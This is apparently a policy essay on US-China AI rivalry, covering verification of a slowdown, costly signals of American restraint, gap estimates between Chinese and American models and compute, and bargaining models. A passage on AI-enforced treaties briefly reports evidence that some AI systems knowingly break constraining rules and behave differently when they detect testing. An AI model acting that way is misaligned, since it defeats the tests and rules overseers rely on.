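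That would explain why China wants American companies to be careful, but not why it would slow its own. Chinese state television has said that the United States should first investigate its companies and let third parties audit them. Amodei's evaluators could partly meet this demand, and Washington could then ask for the same in China.

### Can they check, and what would the United States give up?

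Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers and to look different from ordinary commercial AI. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make such a project harder to detect. Their optimism already looks dated, because Amodei says AI is speeding up AI research across the industry, inside companies that also sell ordinary products.

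Checking that kind of work would probably require inspectors inside the companies, and both governments might see those inspectors as spies. The think tank IFP wants the two governments to prepare verification measures now and write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* suggests adapting arms control methods that work between states with little trust in each other.

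Other critics fear that the United States would lose its leverage. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that whoever wins in AI wins overall. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by only 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. That estimate is a fair defence of testing and reporting rules, but a slowdown of a year or two would reduce the American lead much more unless China slowed down too.

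*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes combining the two approaches by extending the American lead while developing the technology to verify an agreement. That would preserve American leverage but make Beijing more suspicious of any offer to slow down together. A deal that froze the gap at about eight months would appeal to China mainly if China expected to fall further behind.

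## The case for promising not to exploit the lead

If a growing American lead alarms Beijing, the United States could try to reassure China without giving up the lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep doing so. They aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might risk a war to stop the United States from getting it.

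Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a state exploits such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to trample rivals even when it would be easy. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* instead uses "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad.

The United States would show restraint for its own benefit, because it would suffer badly in a war with a rival of similar strength, even if it won. This has some precedent, since at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

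The promise is also narrow. It covers only China's survival, so the United States could still outgrow China and press for better terms on trade or other disputes. Fearon's declining state fears that kind of loss, and the promise wouldn't remove every reason for war. It might still remove enough to prevent war, since B needed only a small guarantee in the two-period war model.

Private companies build most American AI, but a rival may see little difference between them and the government. When Google DeepMind built a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise that left out the companies might therefore do little to reassure Beijing.

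### Four costly signals

Peaceful words alone are weak evidence of intent, so the United States would need costly signals. Fearon described two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by classifying signals by when a state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does next.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does its later behavior affect the cost? | Example |
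|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment costs | Later | No | The upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which make a threatened war less costly to fight |

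Real signals often combine several of these. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo Bay. The evacuation had an immediate cost, but it would have reduced American losses in a war, which made his threats more believable.

Quek tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. When the signal was very costly, all four kinds made the threat more believable. When the cost was only 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, only reducible costs did. These results may not apply to promises of restraint, because a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about costs that would deter an ordinary state.

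### What a promise would have to cost

Patell and Guest's appendix describes a game between a state A, which will soon gain a decisive advantage, and its rival B. A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A promises restraint, and B decides whether to attack. If B attacks, each state loses *c*. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

If A exploits the advantage, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub>, while a restrained A gains nothing. Either type also incurs a penalty *m* for breaking the promise. If A keeps its promise, both states get 0.

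An aggressive A gets *V*<sub>D</sub> − *m* by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it. The promise will therefore hold whatever A's intentions if

*V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*

B still doesn't know whether A is aggressive, but it no longer needs to know.

Suppose that war costs each side 1 and that dominance is worth 5 to an aggressive A. The penalty for breaking the promise must then be at least 5. Sunk costs don't help, because A bears them whether or not it keeps its promise. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 1 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would accept up to 6, because it would both avoid the war and gain dominance, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained A would. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

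This leaves tying hands and reducible costs, but both face what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large today may be small compared with what a decisive advantage would bring. If AI made dominance worth 50 instead of 5, a penalty of 6 would no longer be enough to deter the United States from breaking its promise. The penalty might also shrink, because a dominant state would have less need of the cooperation it would lose by breaking its word. And American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest think a good reputation would still be worth something to a dominant United States, but probably not enough to make its promises credible.

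The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose that a restrained A has a probability *p* of becoming aggressive and that the penalty is too small to stop it. By waiting, B expects to lose *p* times *V*<sub>B</sub>, so it will hold back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>

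If trampling would be ten times as bad for B as a war, B will tolerate at most a 10% chance of it. Three presidential elections, each with a 5% risk of producing an aggressive government, would exceed that limit, since the combined risk is about 14%.

A large enough penalty would solve this problem too, because it would also stop a government that had turned aggressive, unless that government valued dominance more than B expected. Changing aims therefore do the most harm to signals that only show what the present government wants, so a rule that binds later governments is more useful than evidence of the present one's good intentions.

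### Making exploitation impossible

Instead of arranging to lose something if it exploited its lead, the United States could try to make exploitation impossible, or at least very difficult. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacked the abilities needed to dominate a rival, such as the ability to design new superweapons. Or it could build AI that had these abilities but refused to use them, even when the American government asked.

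Developers can't yet do this reliably, since users often get AI models to do things their developers trained them to refuse. Removing dangerous abilities may be just as hard, because they could emerge as a by-product of making AI more capable in general. Even an AI that only did peaceful research could make discoveries that the military later used in weapons.

China would have to check that the AI systems it knew about were safe, that nobody had altered them since, and that the United States had no others. Checking that there were no others might require tracking computing capacity across the whole country to rule out secret data centers.

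The guarantee would also have to cover future AI. If today's models help build the next generation, they would have to refuse to help create a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because developers might need to change an AI's goals to correct a mistake. The same technique could also lock in bad principles.

### What the United States could do now

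Patell and Guest also make weaker, nearer-term proposals, and hope that several together could make a difference. One is to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The government could limit access to versions of the AI without this rule and require a public process for changing it. Officials could get around these restrictions, but doing so would take effort and might cause a scandal.

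Special hardware could in principle stop AI from having certain dangerous abilities, though it may take several years to develop. Regular diplomacy would take few resources and could begin at once. It would be weak evidence of what a dominant United States would do, but it would let Beijing keep checking whether American aims had changed.

The United States could also appoint military leaders with a record of respecting sovereignty and give Congress more control over the use of force. At present, the Pentagon can limit what it tells Congress about its most secret weapons programmes and share some details with only a few members. Presidents have argued that they didn't need Congress's approval for air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025.

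Depending on its wording, a new law might not cover an attack by AI systems. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Congress didn't pass that bill or two later attempts at reform, so China would have reason to doubt that Congress would pass stricter limits.

Such measures could also backfire, because China might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the United States was about to have those weapons. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that misunderstandings become more likely as more governments and companies send signals.

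### Collateral, shields and kill switches

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that are more speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they aren't sure it should.

With an escrow, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This reducible cost doesn't depend on voters or allies being willing to punish the United States. But if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break its promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American AI chips in another country indefinitely and letting American companies use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

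The United States would have to value the chips more than dominance, which is a high bar for any collateral. The host country would also gain leverage over American companies and might threaten to seize the chips for reasons unrelated to the promise.

Active shields are weapons that can only be used defensively. A missile could be designed to fire only after detecting an attack, but the United States could fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy could jam its sensors to keep it locked. A missile that switched itself off in Chinese airspace would be simpler, since it would only need to track its own location. But the United States couldn't use it to retaliate against China, and so would give up some of its ability to deter an attack. Active shields would also reassure China only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal.

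Under automatic degradation, if the United States struck first, some of its important assets would be disabled as punishment. For example, its military data centers could lose power. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic kill switch would be riskier, because an enemy could try to trigger it with false evidence of an American attack. The United States could also build new AI systems that the switch didn't cover.

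### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint would be hard to make credible if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They think real governments will be much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against others.

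Suppose again that B will tolerate a 10% chance of trampling. If B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage, it must be 90% confident that A will keep its promise. If B thinks A has only a 25% chance of gaining the advantage, 60% confidence is enough. If B expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to hold only until then.

This is the most persuasive part of their argument, because modest measures could plausibly raise China's confidence from 50% to 60% but not to 90%. It also makes restraint harder to combine with McGuire's strategy. The more the United States convinces Beijing that China can't catch up, the stronger the American promise of restraint will have to be.

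In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, without giving any country a sudden decisive advantage. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. But he thinks they trust each other too little for this to be enough, so he relies mainly on making American society and AI infrastructure harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. Resilience would protect the United States if reassurance failed, but it wouldn't make China feel safer from American AI.

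### Could AI enforce promises?

AI might eventually provide the enforcer that states lack. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine two countries agreeing to build automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, or independent "treaty bots" that could enforce it on both. In the two-period war model, either arrangement would let A and B sign the binding agreement that both prefer to war.

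AI could also help states make conditional promises. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes, Bachrach and colleagues (2020) explain that these are usually harder to construct than unconditional ones but can achieve more. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that promised to hold back whatever its rival did would give the rival no reason to do the same. If it could commit to holding back only when its rival did, both could gain from cooperating.

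But a state that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. In the simplest bargaining example, both states prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. A could program its army to attack unless it got 0.69, and B would do better to give in. But if B had already programmed its own army to fight rather than concede more than 0.51, neither could back down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments could encourage such extortion and brinkmanship, and make it impossible to back out when the stakes are high. Even a peaceful treaty could remain binding after both countries wanted to end it.

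The AI would also have to obey the treaty. Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that some AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them, and that advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them. So an AI that passed every inspection might still behave differently in a war.

A declining state needs a binding promise before power shifts, but AI good enough to enforce one might arrive only during the shift. The leading state would probably build that AI first, and its rival would then have to trust an enforcer it didn't know how to build.

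## Is the American lead in AI growing or shrinking?

The United States is the rising state in AI if its lead is growing, and China is the rising state if that lead is shrinking. People disagree about which is happening. If the two governments disagree too, that alone can prevent a permanent deal, even when they agree on the present balance.

### Agreeing about today but not tomorrow

Suppose the United States and China divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, according to their relative power at the time. Power is equal in the first period. Washington expects its share to rise to 0.7 in the second, so it wants 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 from a permanent deal. Beijing expects Washington's share to fall to 0.4, leaving China 0.6, so it wants 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Together they want 2.3, but only 2 is available. They can settle only if their combined losses from rivalry would be more than 0.3.

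Now reverse the forecasts, so that each country expects to lose ground.

| American share tomorrow, as each forecasts it | Washington wants | Beijing wants | Permanent American shares both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 0.7, Beijing 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | None |
| Both 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Both 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Washington 0.4, Beijing 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 to 0.6 |

Whether the American lead is growing or shrinking affects the terms of a deal, but a deal is possible in either case as long as the United States and China forecast the same shift in power. It is easiest to reach when each side expects its own position to weaken.

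Political scientists call a similar problem before wars mutual optimism. In 1904, for example, Russia's and Japan's estimates of their own chances of winning added up to well over 100%. Once a war starts, the two sides soon learn which of them was wrong, but a disagreement about next year's AI may not be resolved until then. Exchanging secrets might not resolve it sooner. Each government knows things about its own country's unreleased models that the other doesn't, but much of the disagreement is about questions nobody can answer yet, such as how much AI will speed up AI research.

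The United States and China could instead make the terms depend on how the American lead changes. A deal could give the United States 0.7 tomorrow if its lead grows and 0.4 if it shrinks. Washington would then expect to get 1.2 and Beijing would expect to get 1.1, which is what each wanted. But they would first have to agree on how to measure the lead.

### The gap between models

Most estimates of the American lead compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the comparison is a rough stand-in for the gap between the countries.

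*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index and counting the days since a closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model had appeared.

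So the timing of a measurement matters a lot. If China's best developer released a model every six months, always two months behind, the gap would swing between two months and eight. In July 2026, days after Moonshot and Alibaba launched new models, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that summer, 95 days behind when its weights became public. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published Chow's article.)

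The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But in October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had put the gap in that field at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

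*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers may have tuned their models to public tests, or the answers may have been in the training data. Whether the tests were public or private could explain part of the difference between Raschka's three months and the eight months that McGuire estimated in May.

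Researchers don't agree on the trend either. The analysis of 17 tests found the gap was smallest in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, found it was largest in December 2024, at nearly ten months, and has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. A change of a month or so could also be noise. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158 and Kimi K2.6 at 152, but the uncertainty around each score spans more than 10 points.

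Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society is more confident that the gap is shrinking. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he says it fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. He also cites usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, where four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese. But he says Chinese models cost about a tenth as much, which could explain their popularity even if they aren't as good. And even if the gap did shrink, that doesn't show that controls can't work, because Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad until November.

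Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. By this measure, open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models but improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months rather than every 5.5. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. This prediction is worth testing, though small errors in either rate would change the date a lot.

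None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. They also miss some differences between the countries, since Alibaba keeps some models closed and Amazon has released an open-weight model. Most estimates of the lead since early 2025 fall between two and ten months, and together they don't establish a trend.

### The gap in compute

In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept a large advantage in compute. China didn't quite catch up, but the forecast about compute was right. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one.

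Satellite photographs provide some independent evidence. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used them to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units and estimated how much power the computers could draw based on how much heat the units could remove. They then estimated which Huawei chips filled the buildings. They concluded that the site had about as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which began shipping in 2022, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

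A comparison of two sites can't establish national totals, which are hard to find. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, say published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of only 2.3 to one. But these totals include data centers that do ordinary computing, and Chinese AI chips do less work with the same electricity. China's rapid construction of power plants will help it close the gap only if it can also get enough chips.

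Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip with data quickly enough to keep it busy. In 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and nine times as much computing power for each gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia about 100 times as much total computing power, which explains Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would have 1% of Nvidia's total if it relied on Chinese memory. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

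Production figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies own or rent. They also compare chips by their performance on paper, and Huawei's do worse in practice because its software is less mature. But for work that depends mostly on memory speed, Huawei's newest chips may perform as well as Nvidia's for the same money.

| Estimate | Date | American lead | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
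| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | About 3 months | Unreleased models and closed Chinese ones |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Other abilities, and unreleased models |
| McGuire, Chinese and American AI | May 2026 | 8 months | Models released since |
| Parrack, total compute | October 2026 | 9 to 1 | How well each country uses it |
| Cottier and Bye, two large sites | November 2026 | 14 to 1 | All other data centers |
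| Somala and Bye, chip production | September 2026 | 25 to 1 | Other chipmakers, and American chips in Chinese hands |

### What could widen the gap

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some research steps have to wait for others. At that rate, Chinese developers would need a year to make the progress Americans make in a little over six months, and a four-month gap would grow to almost ten months within a year.

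But the United States has had far more compute for years, and the gap in models hasn't grown that way. One reason may be that AI has only recently begun to do much of the research. Another is that a follower can avoid many failed experiments by seeing what worked for the leader. If American developers keep their best models private for longer, Chinese developers will have less to learn from.

The November rule on renting chips abroad could have a quicker effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all. For a developer that is always two months behind at release, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would raise the average gap from five months to eight. DeepSeek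 already seems short of compute. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports that it limited free users and cut off their long conversations.

The long-run gap may also depend on money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes it as more a question of economics than of ability, because companies need revenue from AI to keep investing in it.

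### Distillation and other ways to catch up

A Chinese company can send a stronger American model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. In a September report, the think tank CNAS (2026) describes unauthorised distillation as one way that Chinese developers get around their shortage of chips.

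A panellist in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* points out that distillation saves a follower time but doesn't get it to the frontier. Distillation could therefore be a reason to expect China to stay close behind the United States, but not to expect China to overtake it.

In September OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers say the companies now put statistical fingerprints in their models' text and give suspicious accounts worse answers, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In October researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead, then three to six months, could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible, so they seem to have thought distillation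 was shortening the lead by three to six months.

Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new limits on compute could delay the model until 2027. This is only one anonymous account, but it fits DeepSeek's estimate.

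Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. He says about half of the world's AI researchers come from China, and that American companies distil models too. Both points are compatible with DeepSeek's estimate, because a country with excellent researchers could still lose several months without access to American models.

Theft could close the gap in models much faster. Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal a finished model, and that American companies aren't on track to protect themselves against a hostile government. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, so China could have the same model as the United States and run only a ninth as many copies.

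Chinese developers also keep finding ways to get better performance from fewer resources. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performs as well as models three or four times its size. Such methods help China most while Americans don't have them, but Graylin notes that Chinese companies usually publish theirs, so American developers can use them with more compute.

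Domestic chips are a slower way for China to catch up. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese technology company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, China can train large models without Nvidia's chips, though not necessarily the best models. China could gain computing power sooner if the United States let Nvidia sell it more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

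### What Chinese experts expect

Chinese experts are often less optimistic about China's prospects than Americans who fear being overtaken. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*. In January 2026, Alibaba's Lin Junyang lowered expectations, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* described other Chinese technology leaders doing the same.

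Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University studied dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI. On the Lawfare podcast he said that Americans worry about China catching up, while the Chinese fear that they still trail the United States and may be falling further behind. This resembles the example with reversed forecasts, where each side expects to lose ground and a deal is easy. But he added that the Chinese hope to use AI to leapfrog the United States militarily in the medium to long term. If both governments think this way, they might agree on terms for the next two or three years but not on permanent ones.

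### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack thinks the length of the American lead in months is a poor guide to how much room the United States has to slow down, because its main advantage is compute.

He proposes that American companies limit the compute they use for research while continuing to sell and use AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has 9. An American company could match China's research with 0.5 units, which would leave the United States 8.5 for everything else, or 17 times what China had left. If the company used twice as much compute for research as China, its research might be about 1.4 times as fast as China's.

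Parrack also thinks slowing down may lose less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft.

He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies equally shared a nine-to-one advantage, each would have 2.25 times as much compute as all of China. By his conversion of compute into speed, each could still do research about 1.5 times as fast, so slowing down would still be possible, but with a smaller margin. His case also assumes that export controls hold. If China's compute tripled, the American advantage would fall to three to one.

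Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise argues that people who expect a slowdown to let China win misjudge China's capabilities. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. The comparison works well for data centers, which researchers can also see from above, but less well for models. Photographs can't show how capable a model is, and Chinese developers can use American models' answers to train their own, while the Soviets had no similar way to build missiles from American ones.

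Even if Vagle and Parrack are right, a deal may not become easier to reach. An American government that stopped fearing China would find it safer to slow down, but it would also ask for more in a permanent settlement because it would expect a better share later.

### What to watch for in 2027

Some evidence should arrive soon. Overseas data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until about mid-February to get an American license.

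| What to watch | Suggests the lead is growing | Suggests the lead is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for overseas data centers | Washington refuses most, and Chinese companies find no substitute | Washington grants many, or companies rent through intermediaries |
| Moonshot's next major model | It takes a year or more, or is far behind on release | It arrives on the usual schedule, within two months of the frontier |
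| Private tests | The gap exceeds ten months | The gap falls below six months |
| Task length | Closed models stay ahead | Open-weight models catch up by about August, as Mozilla's rates imply |
| Chinese chips | Huawei's output falls further behind Nvidia's | A Chinese company trains a leading model entirely on domestic chips |

The gap is best compared on the days when new Chinese models come out, since it always grows between releases. The model gap and the compute gap could also move in opposite directions. If China stole a leading model while Huawei fell further behind, each government could find support for its own forecast.

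The public may not see the most important changes. If American developers used unreleased models to speed up their own research, their lead could grow for months before public tests showed it.

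## If the United States gains in AI while China gains in industry

Even if everyone agreed that the American lead in AI was growing, China could still be the rising state overall. A country's bargaining power also depends on its factories, power plants and weapons, and by most of these measures China is gaining on the United States or already ahead.

### Which country is rising?

At purchasing power parity, which applies the same prices to both countries, China produced 19.6% of the world's output in 2025 and the United States 14.6%, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). At market exchange rates, the American economy is still much larger. Statistics Times (2026), using IMF forecasts from October 2025, puts the lead at $11.2 trillion in 2026, which would make China's economy roughly 65% as large as America's. Purchasing power parity is probably better for comparing how much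 countries can build with their own workers, and market exchange rates for comparing how much they can buy or lend abroad.

China's advantage in manufacturing is clearer. China produces about 28% of the world's manufacturing value added and the United States about 17%, down from 22% in 2004, according to World Bank data cited in Aris's *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (2026). Oxford Economics' *China up the value chain and deeper into export markets* (2026) reports that by 2024 China was the largest exporter in nearly 60% of product categories.

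China is also building power plants much faster than the United States. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, says that China added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, and that in four years it had added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. About 80% of the 2025 additions were solar and wind, which run well below full capacity most of the time, so China's supply of electricity grew less than these figures suggest. But American AI companies increasingly warn that a shortage of power is holding back their data centers.

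Military production is the hardest to compare, because China publishes little about it. McFaul, in *Détente 2.0*, thinks the United States still leads in military power but that China is closing the gap quickly, after investing heavily in ships, missiles, drones and nuclear weapons. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that fighting in the Middle East has used up American long-range weapons and missile interceptors that will take years to replace.

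The United States has the advantage in AI. In May 2025 it had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters, and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. An index of only compute and manufacturing would therefore put the United States ahead if compute had a weight above about 15%, and China ahead otherwise. Which country is rising also depends on the weights. Nobody knows the right ones, and they may change as AI does more of the world's work.

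### Has China's power peaked?

The political scientists Michael Beckley and Hal Brands argue that China is more dangerous because its rise is ending. A country that has grown quickly and sees a slowdown coming may try to take what it wants while it still can. The argument resembles Copeland's, except that China would be acting as the second-strongest power.

China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* argues against basing American policy on the idea that China's power has peaked, but acknowledges much of the evidence for it. China's growth has halved, from 10% a year in 2009–2012 to about 5%. Seventy percent of private wealth is in property, which has slumped, and the population has begun to shrink. In GZERO Media's *Has China’s power peaked?*, written around 2023, the political analyst Ian Bremmer writes that by 2035 China will lose roughly 70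 million working-age adults and gain 130 million older people.

Bremmer disagreed with Beckley, mainly because China was still growing faster than the United States. He also thought China could make up for about half of the demographic loss by raising its low retirement age, and had at least 10 to 15 years to deal with the rest. He cited an IMF forecast that China's economy would grow from 73% of the size of America's to about 87% by 2027, but it has instead fallen to closer to 65%. This supports Beckley's view, though exchange rates and American inflation explain part of the fall, and China is still pulling ahead at purchasing power parity.

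Others expect a dangerous period followed by an American recovery. In the Miami Herald's *Is America in Decline and China Rising?* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat describes a "Chinese decade" in which China's power peaks and the American position is weakest. McFaul also expects the American economy to do better in the long run, but warns that "we have to get to the long run."

Demographic decline by itself gives China little reason to hurry. A loss of 70 million workers is less than a tenth of its working-age population, spread over more than ten years, and two states can usually adjust their terms to a change that slow. A temporary American weakness is more worrying. The Small Wars Journal article warns that Beijing might exploit the shortage of American missiles to attack Taiwan before the United States can replace them. This might tempt China even if its power is still growing, because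 the opportunity would not last.

Chinese leaders' beliefs about the trend matter more than the trend itself. Xi's public confidence suggests he would rather wait, but Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* finds it uncertain whether he privately believes American power is in permanent decline.

### An illustration with two fields

Suppose that in each of two periods, the United States and China divide two prizes, one in AI and one in industry, each worth 1. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the two power shifts cancel out.

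| | American share now | American share after the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Industry | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the two countries negotiate about AI alone, a permanent deal at today's split gives the United States 0.6 per period. It can expect an average of 0.7 by waiting, so it delays. If they negotiate about industry alone, China delays because today's split gives it 0.5 and waiting gives it an average of 0.6.

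If the United States and China negotiate over AI and industry together, they can freeze both splits where they are. The United States then gets 1.1 in each period and China gets 0.9, the same as each would get by waiting. If rivalry reduces each country's payoff by 0.1, both prefer the freeze.

A joint deal is also easier to enforce. After the shifts, the United States could break the AI terms and gain 0.2. But China could then break the industrial terms, and the United States would lose 0.2 from that and another 0.1 from renewed rivalry. It would end up 0.1 worse off than if it had kept its word, and the same is true of China if it breaks the industrial terms first. So the deal can last even though either side is free to revise it. With other numbers, the deal holds as long as the two shifts differ by less than each side's loss from rivalry.

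The example leaves out a drawback of linking the fields. Cheating on AI is hard to detect, so one government might wrongly accuse the other of it, and the accusation could end a trade agreement that was working well.

### If AI strengthens industry, or one shift comes first

The freeze depends on the two fields staying separate. Suppose American AI soon designs better factories and runs the robots in them, so that the United States keeps half of industry while gaining in AI. Its total after the shifts is then 1.3. It can gain 0.2 by breaking the AI terms, and China has no growing strength in industry to punish it with. Beijing would foresee this and not trust the freeze.

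The reverse could also happen. AI needs electricity and chip factories, so China's industrial strength might stop the American share of AI from growing beyond 0.6. The American total would fall to 0.9, and China would be the one with a reason to break the deal.

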